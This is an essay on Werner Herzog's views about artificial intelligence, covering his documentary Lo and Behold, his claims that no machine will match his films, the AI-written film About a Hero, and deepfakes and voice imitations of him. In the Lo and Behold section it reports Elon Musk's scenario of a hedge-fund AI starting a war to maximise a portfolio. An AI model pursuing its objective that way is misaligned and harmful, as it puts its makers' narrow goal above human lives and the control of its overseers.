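# Werner Herzog's views on artificial intelligence

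## Who Herzog is and what he said about AI in 2016

Werner Herzog (born 1942) is a German film director, writer and occasional actor who has made more than 70 features and documentaries. In 2016 he released a documentary about the internet, *Lo and Behold, Reveries of the Connected World*, and interviewers have asked him about artificial intelligence ever since. He has told them that no machine will make films like his, that AI will dominate warfare and blur the truth, that it has great uses in science, and that people should not let devices do their thinking for them.

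Three of his other films help introduce him. In *Aguirre, the Wrath of God* (1972), a mad conquistador hunts for gold in Peru. In *Fitzcarraldo* (1982), the hero wants to bring opera to the Amazon and has to get a ship over a hill. Herzog refused to use special effects and, as PBS News Hour recounted, had his actors and crew drag a real ship over land. *Grizzly Man* (2005) is a documentary about Timothy Treadwell, who lived among bears in Alaska until they killed him. Herzog narrates it in the solemn, Bavarian-accented English that impressionists love to imitate. He is still working at 84. Mastazza's *Werner Herzog, pittore degli stati d'animo* (2026) mentions a Golden Lion for his career at Venice in 2025 and a new film, *Bucking Fastard*, in competition there in 2026.

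Herzog grew up in a mountain valley with no running water and made his first phone call at 17. He told No Film School (*Herzog Tells NFS*, 2016) that he paid for his first film by welding on the night shift in a steel factory while still at school. Prospect's *Mr Infinite* (2023) adds that he rode bullocks in a Mexican rodeo and walked 1,000 miles to propose to a lover. At his Rogue Film School, a weekend seminar, he taught lockpicking and travelling on foot. Some of this is legend-building, but it also reflects his view that people come to understand the world by moving through it with their bodies, which a computer doesn't do.

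He also likes to provoke, and he exaggerates with a straight face. In WNYC Studios' *Werner Herzog Defends His “Ecstatic” Approach to the Truth*, a 2023 conversation with David Remnick of The New Yorker, he said he would rather be dead than visit a psychoanalyst. Asked in LAist's *Werner Herzog takes on the internet* (2016) whether he was optimistic about the internet, he replied that he would become pessimistic about electricity once someone strapped him into an electric chair. The number in his claim that no computer will match his films in the next 4,500 years is a similar exaggeration, but he seems to mean the rest of the claim.

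Herzog seems to stand by his reports of what he has done, but the figures and images he uses in conversation are often there for effect. When the critic Dwight Garner opened a review of Herzog's memoir by saying he didn't believe a word of it, Herzog answered that the book had survived fact-checking from every side, and that he did move a ship over a mountain. The distinction is only a rough guide, but Herzog himself complained to LAist that people online "do not read text in context anymore", after a spoof letter from him to his cleaning woman went viral and nearly everyone thought it was real.

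### Ecstatic truth

In his films, Herzog seeks what he calls ecstatic truth, a truth deeper than bare fact that art reaches through invention and staging. His usual example is the Manhattan telephone directory. It has four million correct entries, he told Remnick, but someone who knew them all would still not know why one of its many James Millers cries into his pillow every night.

Herzog casts his documentaries, rehearses people and has them repeat things. *Little Dieter Needs to Fly* is about an American prisoner of war who escaped from the Pathet Lao, the communist forces in Laos. The man first took 42 minutes to tell Herzog the key story of his ordeal. Herzog needed it much shorter, but details dropped out when he shortened it, so they did it five times until the telling was intense enough. The audience sees the man perform a story that he had lived through.

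Remnick said he would happily publish work made this way but might file it under fiction, and Herzog had no objection. Herzog is equally open about the method in TIME's *Werner Herzog on Why You’ll Never Find Him on Facebook or Twitter*, where he says that he directs and stages, and that everybody in front of his camera knows it. This openness protects the people he films more than viewers, who usually can't tell a first take from a fifth. A director who works like this cannot object to AI fakery just because it is made up, so any complaint he has must have another basis.

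### The AI he is asked about now, and the AI he filmed

Most of the questions Herzog gets today concern generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or video after training on very large collections of existing work. Generative AI that handles text is called a language model. It is trained on an enormous body of writing, split into words and parts of words. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the piece that actually came next would get a slightly higher probability. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can write by picking a likely next piece, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers usually train it further, for instance on examples of good answers, but it still works by predicting the next piece. Many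 image generators instead learn to remove random noise from pictures. They can then start from pure noise and work towards a picture that fits a written description.

Chatbots of this sort became widely used only in late 2022. When Herzog was filming *Lo and Behold* in 2015, AI meant robots, self-driving cars and speculation about what might come. His 2016 remarks are about those things, so it would be a mistake to read them as early judgments of chatbots.

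### *Lo and Behold*

The film began as a series of short online advertising videos for NetScout, an American network monitoring and security company. Its marketing chief, Jim McNiel, set out to recruit Herzog, and later told the story in an Adweek piece, *An Unexpected Journey With Werner Herzog*, now on the website of the security firm Mitnick Security. Herzog first said that he did not do commercials, and then that the internet didn't interest him. McNiel sent him a news report about a severed cable that had cut off much of Arizona. Herzog replied that losing the internet would only put everyone back in the 1980s, when he had got by fine. McNiel said it would be the 1880s. Herzog agreed to take part, and during the shoot he wrote to McNiel that the material was turning into a feature film.

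Accounts of who controlled the film differ in emphasis. According to Motherboard, Herzog had final cut, and NetScout asked him only to remove some of the more abhorrent comments by internet trolls, which he agreed with. In its press release, NETSCOUT (2016), the company claims "a key role" in developing the story and in the production. Herzog told TIME that NetScout was like the sponsor of an opera in which Pavarotti sings, though The Creators Project reports that he called the film an "infomercial" in the production notes.

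The money probably did not shape what he says about AI, which NetScout had no obvious reason to care about. On the fragility of the network the influence is easier to see. The man who had got by fine in the 1980s was telling PBS News Hour by August 2016 that civilisation would collapse along with the internet and that billions would die. That is McNiel's pitch, much enlarged. (McNiel is of course telling a story in which he wins the argument.)

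Herzog did no research beforehand. He told LAist that he arrived with a "bucket list" of things that fascinated him, including artificial intelligence, video game addiction and the recording of thoughts. The film's ten chapters begin with the first message between two computers, in 1969, and go on to cover the glories of the internet, its dark side, people who live without it, its possible end, artificial intelligence and the future. Film Comment's *Film of the Week* found the result cursory and Herzog a poor interviewer, too pleased with his guests to press them.

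Much of the film's AI material comes from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. *CMU Scientists Star in Werner Herzog's Latest Film* (Rea and Spice, 2016) lists a four-limbed robot called CHIMP, a robot soccer team and a brain-imaging centre among the things he filmed there. The soccer researchers want their robots to beat the human world champions one day. Herzog asks one of them whether he loves Robot 8, the team's star, and he says yes. Another roboticist says it would be great to have anything with the intelligence of a cockroach. Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford roboticist, says that when a person crashes a car, only that driver learns from the mistake, whereas a self-driving car could pass the lesson to every other car at once.

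The most developed argument about danger comes from Elon Musk, in a scene transcribed in *Watch Elon Musk Divulge His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (Hackett, 2016). Musk is less afraid of an AI with a will of its own than of one that faithfully pursues its "utility function", the quantity its makers have told it to maximise. Suppose a hedge fund tells its AI only to maximise the value of a portfolio. To do so, the AI could bet against consumer companies, buy shares in arms manufacturers, and start a war, even if nobody involved wanted one. Herzog then cuts to a statue of a Cylon, a murderous robot from the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, and observes that such an attack would be "much more prosaic" than an invasion by the aliens in SpaceX's reception area. The joke fits Musk's scenario, which requires no malice from the machine, but Herzog does not build on Musk's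 reasoning.

Herzog's own contribution is to ask one guest after another whether the internet dreams of itself. He takes the question from a remark he attributes to the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, that war sometimes dreams of itself. Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain gives the most down-to-earth reply, that the web is the internet's dream in the sense that Tim Berners-Lee invented it on top of the existing internet and let anyone use it. On this reading, "dream" means something people later added to the network, and doesn't require the network to have an inner life.

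### The 2016 interviews

Herzog's fullest statement on AI from 2016 is *Director Werner Herzog Talks About The Intersection of Humanity And Artificial Intelligence*, in the September/October issue of Popular Science. The magazine printed his words without the questions, so readers can't tell what prompted each remark. He is friendlier to the subject than his reputation suggests. He calls AI research a "beautiful" field and says he is surprised by how quickly AI came upon people, because photography and cinema both had long lines of predecessors.

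He then says that calling the internet and artificial intelligence evil is "too primitive" a judgment. He said much the same all year. He told TIME that the internet is like electricity, which nobody calls good or evil, and that the evil is in humans. He told Hayley Tsukayama that a verdict either way would be silly, and blamed an American habit of watching everything as if it were a western.

In his Popular Science interview, Herzog worries about overdependence. He says people should develop their own intelligence and not rely on the artificial kind, which "will never really replace human interaction". His example is the group in West Virginia, filmed for the last scene of *Lo and Behold*, who play bluegrass together around a fire. He tends to mix two worries in his 2016 interviews. One is that too many essential services, including the water supply, fail if the network fails. Engineers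 can do something about that, and Herzog told LAist that they should disentangle these services. The other, which no backup system would fix, is that people's minds go slack when they no longer read or think for themselves.

Herzog is calm about AI's effect on work. He says it will "augment" people, help with chores, and take over certain jobs, as mechanical looms replaced hand weavers and bulldozers replaced horses, while creating many others. The comparison only works if each machine does one narrow thing, which he acknowledges when he says AI replaces human beings "only for very specific things". That reasonably described the robots he had just filmed, but it would not apply to a system that can do many kinds of work, and he offers no argument for that case.

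In the final passage, Herzog says his deepest question while making the film was whether the internet has a self. He says it might already be dreaming and hiding this from us. His instinct is that it will become so complex that it "might become self-reflective". Atkinson put the question more precisely in *Werner Herzog Wants To Know*, asking at what point the sum of the internet's data and analysis amounts to an intelligence of its own.

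The best argument for the idea is an analogy with the brain, whose cells understand nothing individually but, when enough of them are connected in the right way, produce a creature that can think about itself. The internet also connects an enormous number of simple parts, so perhaps a self could arise there too, without anyone planning it. But the parts would have to be connected in the right way, and complexity alone doesn't ensure that. Weather systems are extremely complex, and nobody thinks they are self-aware. The internet's basic function is to carry data from one machine to another, and Herzog names nothing in it that would keep track of the whole or do anything with the result. His suggestion that it may be hiding its dreams weakens the case further, because then even silence counts as evidence. It is also hard to reconcile with his statement to TIME that the internet has no human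 qualities. He presents all this as instinct rather than a finding, and it is best treated that way.

People now ask a related question about language models, which learn from a large amount of text from the internet and can produce fluent sentences about themselves. But that question is about particular programs, and no answer to it would show that Herzog was right about the network.

Sam Fragoso interviewed Herzog for The New Republic in January 2016, during the Sundance festival, but Herzog said almost nothing about AI itself. He talked about not owning a mobile phone, the value of long books, and the twenty-first century as a "century of solitude", in which people grow lonelier as their means of communication multiply. Two of his answers came close to the subject. Asked where love fits in, he wondered about "the dishwasher that falls in love with the fridge" and then said that real love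 occurs among human beings. He also said that mind-reading had surprised him most while filming. He explained that an MRI scanner picks up radio waves from the brain and shows different patterns for someone reading English and someone reading Portuguese. Such experiments actually track blood flow, not brainwaves. The error is harmless, but it shows that his technical descriptions are not fully reliable.

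### Later statements

Apart from *The Future of Truth*, his book on fact and fakery, what Herzog has said about AI since then has mostly come in the same form: short answers to interviewers, often while he was promoting a film or a book. He also says that he does not use AI. His remarks are therefore good evidence of what he believes and poor evidence of what the systems can do. The main occasions were these:

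- 2024: an interview with the news agency AFP.
- 2025: a conversation with the comedian Conan O'Brien.
- September 2025: an interview about *The Future of Truth*, in Fortune's *Legendary filmmaker Werner Herzog on the ‘phenomenal stupidities’ of his beloved L.A* (2025).
- 2026: an interview with the film site IndieWire.
- 18 September 2026: a press conference at the San Sebastián film festival, on the day he received its Donostia Award, covered in ABC Color's *Herzog pide a los jóvenes evitar "una vida dictada por algoritmos"* (2026).
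- 24 September 2026: an interview with the German newspaper taz about that award and *Bucking Fastard*, by Abeltshauser (2026), in *Regisseur Werner Herzog im Interview*.

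## Can a machine make a film as good as his?

Herzog made his most quoted remark about AI at the Sundance film festival in January 2016, a few days after the premiere of *Lo and Behold*. In the film, Sebastian Thrun suggests that an AI might one day make better films than Herzog does. When No Film School asked about this, Herzog said "Absolutely not!" and added that "a computer will not create a film as good as mine". Jim McNiel of NetScout, who was sitting with him, said "In your lifetime", and Herzog replied "In the next four and a half thousand years!" People now quote this as a single sentence ending in "4,500 years", often with "make" in place of "create". The meaning is the same, but Herzog gave the number as a comeback to McNiel rather than as a forecast.

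An applicant to Herzog's film school had recently sent him three films edited by a random computer program. He found them senseless, but said such work might make a little more sense in the future. He ruled out a computer making a good film because computers have no human experience. He said a computer will never appreciate the scent of your own baby's head, and that people create stories a computer will not match because they have many experiences like that.

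In December 2024, Herzog told AFP that AI would be "a wonderful tool for real estate", because someone in Paris could use it to walk through a house in Hawaii, but that it was not a tool for storytelling. The Peninsula published the interview as *Herzog says 'stereotypical' AI inferior to human directors* (2024). He said AI could write a stereotypical screenplay or even make a stereotypical film, but was "too stupid" to make films as good as his. He admitted that some of its poetry had impressed him. He may have been thinking of *I Am Code*, a book of poems by code-davinci-002, a predecessor of ChatGPT. According to Goethe-Institut's *Every Man for Himself and Code Against All*, he had agreed by November 2023 to narrate the audiobook.

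Herzog told Conan O'Brien in 2025 that he had seen short films made entirely by AI, including the story and the acting. "They look completely dead," he said, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Werner Herzog on AI-Generated Movies*. He thought they showed only the lowest common denominator of what is on the internet.

He expanded on this around the turn of 2025–26 in an interview with Der Spiegel, which Cinema Without Borders published in English. AI can only imitate, he said, and because the internet rewards whatever gets clicks, the imitation comes out as commercial mainstream cinema. Asked whether AI can dream, he said that in some sense it already can, since it can generate a whole dream sequence from script to sound. But these dreams are "stillborn", with a perfectly smooth surface and a whispering tone of optimism. He also gave a new deadline: for the next 2,000 years, no AI will make a film even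 half as good as one of his. (Taken literally, this leaves the last 2,500 years of the original claim undefended.)

In September 2026 Herzog told IndieWire that some filmmaking is "so standardized that AI can step in". He would welcome AI to replace "all the idiots who are into nothing but repeating", according to The A.V. Club's *Werner Herzog invites AI "filmmakers" to fail*. Earlier, when Der Spiegel asked him about film workers losing their jobs, he said he despised a culture of lamentation and told filmmakers to roll up their sleeves and make films AI could never make. That is decent advice for directors, but it isn't much use to people who build sets or mix sound for standardised films and have no say in the script.

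### The argument behind the boast

Herzog has not laid this out as a formal argument, but his remarks fit together into one:

1. Generative AI learns from existing work, so it produces what is typical of that work.
2. Good films depart from the typical.
3. A worthwhile departure takes imagination, and imagination draws on lived experience.
4. Machines have no lived experience.
5. So machines cannot make good films, or at least not films like his.

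Herzog told O'Brien and Der Spiegel that AI produces only what is common on the internet, and he said at Sundance that computers lack human experience. His scorn for repetition implies that good films depart from what is typical. He also ties good stories to experience, but he leaves readers to infer that experience lets a filmmaker do this.

A language model predicts likely text, so it leans towards what is typical of the text it learned from. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers trained in American master's programmes, and the models ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for passages of up to 450 words in the manner of 50 award-winning authors. A panel of 159 trained writers and ordinary readers then judged pairs of passages without knowing which was which.

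When the models worked only from a prompt, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages. The odds ratio for the AI text was 0.13 on quality, where 1 would mean no preference. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors. The preference reversed, with odds ratios for the AI text of 1.87 on quality and 8.16 on faithfulness to the author's style.

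Herzog is right that ordinary chatbots write flatly, but he is probably wrong that they have to. Much of the flatness seems to come from how developers train these systems, and more training on one distinctive writer's work can remove it. However, the experiment tested 450-word pieces of writing, which are far shorter and simpler to make than a film. The models also copied styles that human authors had invented, which Herzog would call mimicry, and the experiment did not test whether a machine can invent its own style.

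It is also easy to break with the typical if nothing else matters. The randomly edited films from 2016 broke every convention of editing, and Herzog thought they were senseless. Meanwhile, plenty of good westerns follow the rules of the genre. The important ability is telling a good departure from a pointless one, so the argument depends mostly on what Herzog says about experience.

The best argument for Herzog's claim is that a director who has held a child, or been badly frightened, can recognise the detail that will move other people, while a model has only descriptions. But Herzog himself often works from other people's descriptions, as in *Little Dieter Needs to Fly*, which tells an escaped prisoner's story. He could reasonably reply that he had enough experience of his own to recognise what was true in the telling, but that narrows his claim to saying that a storyteller needs some first-hand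 experience to judge second-hand accounts. He gives no evidence that a system with a vast supply of second-hand accounts could not learn to judge them well enough.

The poetry is a more awkward problem for him. If a program that has never smelled anything wrote poems that impressed Herzog, then good poems don't require experience, and he would need to say why films are different. They may be, since a film has to stay coherent for much longer and across pictures, sound and performance, but he hasn't made that argument. Gizmodo also quotes his book *The Future of Truth*, where he writes that AI "arrives at strategies and decisions that were not programmed in it by humans", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it can only imitate.

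"Too stupid" is no longer accurate as a general description of AI either. AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. One result, found with the AI model Fable, was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that it is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success in film, because nobody can check a film for correctness as mathematicians can check a counterexample. But Herzog's remark is now defensible only as a claim about imagination or experience.

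Paul Schrader, the director who wrote *Taxi Driver*, holds nearly the opposite view. In January 2025 he wrote on Facebook that he had asked ChatGPT for film ideas in the manner of many directors, including himself and Ingmar Bergman, and that every idea was good, original and fleshed out. He also sent it one of his old scripts and got back notes as good as any he had received from a film executive, or better. He asked why writers should spend months searching for an idea when AI can supply one in seconds. Schrader knows the work and has a professional stake in it, so his testimony deserves some weight. But an idea is a small part of a film, an idea in the manner of Bergman is an imitation, and a film executive's notes may not be a very high standard.

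### *About a Hero*

The Polish director Piotr Winiewicz built a film around the Sundance remark. *About a Hero* opened the Amsterdam documentary festival IDFA in November 2024, and Herzog's 4,500-year claim appears on screen at the start. In the story, Herzog travels to the invented German town of Getunkirchenburg to investigate the death of Dorem Clery, who worked in a kitchen appliance factory. Winiewicz cuts between this murder mystery and real interviews about AI, including one with the comedian Stephen Fry.

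Work began in 2018, when few ready-made tools existed. The engineer Esbern Kaspersen trained a language model on Herzog's books, interviews and voice-over transcripts, and the team named it Kaspar, after the foundling Kaspar Hauser in one of Herzog's films. The producer Mads Damsbo described the first test to Bye in *“About a Hero” Doc Written by AI Trained on Werner Herzog Corpus*. Kaspersen typed in the word "something", and the model's text included a line about "a hero dreaming up surprisingly ordinary dreams", which gave the film its title.

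Winiewicz told anlen and Cizek in *The Synthesis* that the team produced the script by generating a stretch of text, using its last sentence as the next prompt, and repeating this many times. He and Anna Juul, who share the writing credit with Kaspar, then edited the text heavily. *A Herzog Movie Made by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), from the Karlovy Vary film festival (KVIFF), adds that the AI wrote no dialogue.

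The Ukrainian company Respeecher and the American company Gamely produced the imitation of Herzog's voice, according to Business Doc Europe's *IDFA opening film interview* (2024). Herzog appears on screen as a deepfake, a synthetic likeness of a real person. The rest was a fairly normal shoot, with actors such as Vicky Krieps on carefully built sets. The director, Piotr Winiewicz, wanted an artificial look, inspired by Thomas Demand, who builds paper models and photographs them. But he told Cineuropa in *Piotr Winiewicz • Director of About a Hero* (2024) that he had no interest in AI-generated images. Video generators improved so much during production that viewers now suspect that his real sets are fake.

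The makers had presented a set of rules in 2022, which Bye read back to them:

- People would step in only to make the story more coherent, and would embrace Kaspar's aesthetic.
- They would film Kaspar's script as faithfully as they could.
- They could improvise an interview if the script only described it.
- They could ask Kaspar for new scenes, as long as they kept to the core story.
- A second camera would document the whole process.

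The filmmakers tried the second camera but gave it up. They also broke the rule about coherence. Kaspar generated a scene in which a toaster makes advances to Clery's widow, much like a stock scene of a man pursuing a woman. The filmmakers thought it was sexist and reversed the roles, so the widow seduces the toaster. Human rewriting therefore contributed a good deal to one of the film's stranger moments.

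Screen Daily's reviewer thought the film wandered without reaching a particular conclusion and worked best as a Herzog parody (*IDFA opener is an uneven AI-generated hybrid murder mystery*, 2024). The reviewer enjoyed the narrator's description of the town as "a place of undetailed whereabouts and global insignificance", but found the voice not quite right and the figure on screen unconvincing. Variety called the film "blithely incoherent", according to The A.V. Club. Winiewicz himself described the script to Business Doc Europe as "quite banal", and told Bye that he didn't believe the film would work without the interviews.

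Winiewicz attributes Herzog's attitude to technophobia and an inherent sense of superiority, and calls it "romantic" to believe that the individual human artist will always beat AI. He told the audience at Karlovy Vary that people had made a lot of terrible films in 120 years of cinema without AI. Even if Winiewicz is right about why Herzog holds his belief, it could still be true. The two men also disagree less than they seem to. Winiewicz told Cineuropa that nobody can make a "Herzog" film, and when anlen and Cizek asked whether AI was a tool or an author, he said it was a tool.

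Damsbo made a better argument for AI in film, that it could let people tell stories they could not otherwise afford to film. Herzog ought to have some sympathy for this, since at Sundance he was delighted that a feature could now cost as little as $10,000, though he wanted young directors to earn the money by working somewhere like a lunatic asylum.

In the 2026 IndieWire interview, Herzog acknowledged that Winiewicz had never meant *About a Hero* to remake any of his films, only to be "something in the spirit" (Landymore, 2026, *Werner Herzog Demolishes Talentless Hacks Who Use AI to Imitate Other Filmmakers*). He had told Winiewicz that the idea was "phenomenally, abysmally stupid" and that he would fail. "And it is a failure, period," he said. If the standard is a film as good as Herzog's, that seems right, and Winiewicz doesn't claim otherwise. But the film is weak evidence about what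 AI can do. The model was, in Winiewicz's words, "very primitive", and because people selected its text, rewrote it, filmed it and edited the result, even a masterpiece made this way would not have refuted Herzog.

### What would settle it

A fair test would have to keep people out of the machine's work. Someone could give a current AI system a brief and a budget, let nobody select or edit what it produced, and ask several good directors to make films to the same brief. Viewers who know Herzog's work well would then rank all the films without knowing who made them. If the machine's films repeatedly ranked level with the best of the others, that would be strong evidence against Herzog's claim. If they came last, he would be right for now, but a newer system could be tested the following year. His claim would be confirmed only if machines kept failing until about the year 6516.

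Even this test would be hard to accept as final, because Herzog's phrase is "as good as mine" and there is no agreed measure of how good *Aguirre* is. He could always reject the viewers' ranking. A blind test would also hide part of what people admire in his films, which is that the ship in *Fitzcarraldo* and the bears in *Grizzly Man* were real. If that counts towards how good a film is, a fully generated film can never match these two, even if it looks identical. This might be a stronger argument than the one Herzog makes, though it concerns where the images come from and not how clever the machine is. Since he happily stages and rehearses scenes, he would have to distinguish events staged for a camera from events that never took place.

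### Did Herzog consent to *About a Hero*?

Accounts of his part in the film differ:

- **2018.** Winiewicz contacted Herzog and received an audio memo. He told Business Doc Europe that Herzog expressed scepticism but gave his blessing, because he believes in free speech.
- **May 2024.** Herzog watched the film with Winiewicz, who told anlen and Cizek that Herzog would not take him to court. Herzog saw more of James Joyce in it than of himself, "which was not a compliment".
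- **November 2024.** The film's logline, quoted in Beyond the Green Door's *The Film Is Not About AI, Not About Werner Herzog* (2024), had it "unwittingly starring Werner Herzog". Winiewicz called him an involuntary actor who had given his permission.
- **July 2025.** Winiewicz told the Karlovy Vary audience that Herzog kept telling him not to make the film while advising him on how to make it. At one point Herzog threatened to sue if he released it without permission, but in the end he gave "the green light".
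- **September 2026.** Herzog told IndieWire that Winiewicz had wanted him to explain things and lend his voice, and that he had refused to take part. "You are alone," he recalled saying, before adding that he respected free speech and that Winiewicz should go ahead and fail. Days later, gen-ai.news' *‘About a Hero,’ AI-Generated Docu-Mystery Featuring Synthetic Werner Herzog, Debuts Trailer* (2026) reported that the makers had trained the AI with his "explicit consent".

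The two men's accounts are mostly compatible. Both remember Herzog disliking the idea and appealing to free speech, and he could easily have refused to help while letting the film go ahead. Only Winiewicz reports the threat to sue, and he did so in a talk where he was trying to be funny, though his earlier relief about not going to court is consistent with it.

The claim of "explicit consent" is harder to support. Winiewicz told Bye that the film "was signed off", but he didn't say what Herzog had agreed to. Someone who invokes free speech may only mean that he has no right to stop a film, which is different from licensing his voice and writings to train a model. Audiences hear a message in which Herzog seems to give his blessing, ending with a curt "good luck!". Bye asked the makers whether the recording of Herzog at the beginning was real. They wouldn't tell him, and Winiewicz said only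 that not all of the voice-over was generated. An opening caption warns viewers to be careful about trusting what they see and hear.

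## What he says of AI's dangers, benefits and hype

Herzog has a low opinion of AI as an artist, but he expects it to matter enormously elsewhere. In a 2025 conversation with Conan O'Brien, he said AI films look dead, but he also praised AI's uses in science and said it was "already en route to take over warfare". Gizmodo quotes him as adding that it "will be the overwhelming face of warfare of the future".

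### War

He has said little more about this since. Near the end of 2025 he told Der Spiegel that warfare will change, according to the English version published by Cinema Without Borders. In Freakonomics Radio's *Werner Herzog Isn’t Afraid* (February 2026), the host Stephen Dubner asked whether AI might make a good teaching tool, and Herzog replied that people have to be "very, very vigilant when it comes to warfare". He doesn't specify whether he means drones that choose their own targets, software that suggests targets to officers, or cyberattacks. By "take over" he probably means that AI will become the main way armies fight, given his sentence about the "face of warfare", though the phrase could also suggest machines seizing control.

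Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, at UN talks in Geneva for more than a decade. In Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Expertin*, the AI expert Jutta Weber argues that ethical warfare with such weapons is hardly possible and calls for clear limits on their use. The newspaper also reports that AI weapons are fundamentally changing warfare. This supports the direction of Herzog's forecast but doesn't show that AI already does most of the fighting, so "overwhelming" is still a guess.

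### The false Neros

Herzog writes at greatest length about AI and fakery in *The Future of Truth*. The German original, *Die Zukunft der Wahrheit* (Herzog, 2024), came out a year before the English translation, so he wrote its passages on AI before most of the interviews people now quote.

Much of the book is a history of deception. The Kirkus review of *The Future of Truth* mentions his earliest example, from about 1275 BCE, when the pharaoh Ramses II claimed a great victory at the battle of Kadesh, which was inconclusive at best. He also describes the fake trading floor, with banks of telephones and computers, that the energy company Enron built to look busy.

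Herzog tells the story of impostors who appeared in Asia Minor and northern Greece after the Roman emperor Nero killed himself. People who believed them gave them banquets, but the first two were beheaded when they were found out. Fortune quotes Herzog as writing that popular belief in Nero's return still lasted into the fifth century. He compares Nero to Elvis Presley, whose impersonators still perform in Tokyo's parks.

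The men who posed as the emperor Nero show that people fell for impostors long before there were computers. Their example is less reassuring about AI, because a false Nero had to resemble the emperor, appear in person and risk execution, which must have limited the number of impostors, whereas someone with a voice-cloning program can deceive people from home. Herzog knows that the scale has changed. Kirkus Reviews quotes him on AI's potential for "comprehensive, mass supervision, of disinformation, of manipulation on a vast scale".

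The end of the story also casts doubt on Herzog's advice. He told O'Brien that anyone who is curious and looks at different sources will find out "very quickly" that something is invented. Many Romans could presumably have found out that Nero was dead, yet the belief that he was alive survived for centuries.

Herzog follows this advice himself. He told Der Spiegel that on important matters he looks at what China's news agency, Al Jazeera and the Vatican are saying. This is sensible because the three have different biases, so their agreement is some evidence that a story is true. It works less well if one person can use AI to fill a hundred websites with versions of the same story, because those sources only look independent.

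He gave Dubner a simpler rule for deepfakes. If a perfect replica of Dubner appears in a pornographic film, people should ask Dubner whether he really did it. This works when they can ask him in person, but most viewers can't reach the person they are watching. Someone caught in a genuine recording also has every reason to call it fake.

Reviewers wanted more from the book on this subject. Pressly (2026), in *Werner Herzog Between Fact and Fiction*, complains that the AI chapter lists some things language models do passably, prints a few "execrable" poems and stops after reporting that an AI-generated photograph won a competition. The German edition credits *I Am Code*, the collection whose audiobook Herzog agreed to narrate, so these may well be the poems that impressed him. The New Republic's *Werner Herzog Is Ready for the Post-Truth World* finds his remedies a bit flat, since they are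 mainly to read more, tweet less and spend time in the natural world. Herzog does convey some urgency near the end, where he writes, "We don't have much time to grow up" (quoted in Engelsberg Ideas' *Werner Herzog's truth*).

### The Infinite Conversation

On a website called The Infinite Conversation, an AI imitation of Herzog talks endlessly with an AI imitation of the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek. The programmer Giacomo Miceli put it online in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, and explained how he made it in the Scientific American article *What an Endless Conversation with Werner Herzog Can Teach Us about AI*.

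Miceli first created Herzog's voice using Coqui TTS, a free toolkit for synthesising speech. He took a model that could already produce speech and trained it further on recordings of Herzog, which were easy to get because there are hundreds of hours of interviews, voice-overs and audiobooks. After each training cycle, he could listen to a sample and hear the voice getting closer to Herzog's. He then did the same for Žižek. For the words, he further trained a commercial language model on texts by each man, so that it would predict what Herzog or Žižek might plausibly say next. A simple program controls the flow of the conversation.

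The project took a couple of months. Miceli made the conversation endless to show how much disinformation these tools can produce. He realised while making it that he could generate fake dialogue, voices included, in less time than it takes to listen to it, which gave him the site's name. He calls the site a warning, because the same tools could make speeches that ruin a politician's reputation, or flood people with false news. Herzog was easy to imitate because so many recordings of him exist, but by 2023 Microsoft had announced a system, VALL-E, that its researchers said could imitate any voice from three seconds of audio.

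The talk is often nonsense. The imitation Herzog sometimes speaks of chickens with compassion, though the real Herzog loathes them. In a sample Miceli published, the imitation says that the next step in evolution is to make humans artificially intelligent, that the UN will have to prevent this, and that people should put their energy into it. He also tells Žižek that he looks "like a mountain sheep, completely lost". Miceli thinks listeners forgive the contradictions because they expect philosophers to be obscure.

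In *The Future of Truth*, Herzog grants that the voices are very accurate but calls the conversation "meaningless twaddle". He writes that the grammar and vocabulary are right but the dialogue is soulless and dead. This is a fair judgment of the sample, but Miceli never claimed to have made good philosophy, and his warning doesn't depend on it. A fraudster who clones a voice to ask for a bank transfer doesn't need to be profound. Language models have also become far more coherent since 2022, so listeners can't rely on nonsense to identify a fake.

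Herzog seems more amused than hurt by imitations of him. He writes that one can find him, "or 'me'", reading children's books aloud and offering wisdom to confused people. He told Der Spiegel that AI now imitates his voice more convincingly than actors can, and that he had launched a counterattack: "If AI imitates me, I will imitate AI." He did an impression of a machine for the introduction to a video game.

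### Can he object to fakes when he invents things himself?

Herzog's documentaries contain inventions that viewers cannot spot. *Lessons of Darkness* (1992), about Kuwait after the Gulf War, opens with a sentence about the collapse of the stellar universe, credited to the French thinker Blaise Pascal. Herzog wrote the sentence himself because he wanted the audience to enter the film at "a high elevation". In *Family Romance, LLC*, about a Japanese business that hires out stand-in relatives, he doesn't tell viewers that actors are playing the stand-ins.

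Pressly asks what separates a director like Herzog from conspiracy theorists and propagandists, who also invent things to make people believe in a vision. Pressly finds it a little too easy to answer that Herzog makes films about ski jumpers and cave paintings while propagandists seek political power. That answer leaves out the viewer, who is misled in either case.

Herzog has the materials for a better reply. He insists, according to The New Republic, that he always makes his inventions public. He also thinks the rules depend on the job. He told Dubner that journalists had better check their facts because they have a responsibility to their readers, and are not poets "just inventing the world". He applied the stricter rule to his own memoir, which he says took three times as long to fact-check as to write. (He is less strict in conversation. In the same interview he gave the Manhattan telephone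 directory, his standard example of dull accuracy, four and a half million entries, and Dubner told listeners afterwards that the true figure was perhaps two million.)

These points suggest judging an invention by whether the work still has its intended effect once the audience knows about it, though Herzog hasn't stated this test himself. Someone who learns that Herzog wrote the Pascal line can watch *Lessons of Darkness* again and be just as moved, but a faked recording of a politician taking a bribe is useless to its maker once everyone knows it is fake. Herzog's story about playing a priest in a film in Panama fits this test. A man asked him to hear his confession, and Herzog explained that he was an actor. The man insisted, confessed to at least five acts of adultery on camera and went away thrilled with an absolution he knew was fake.

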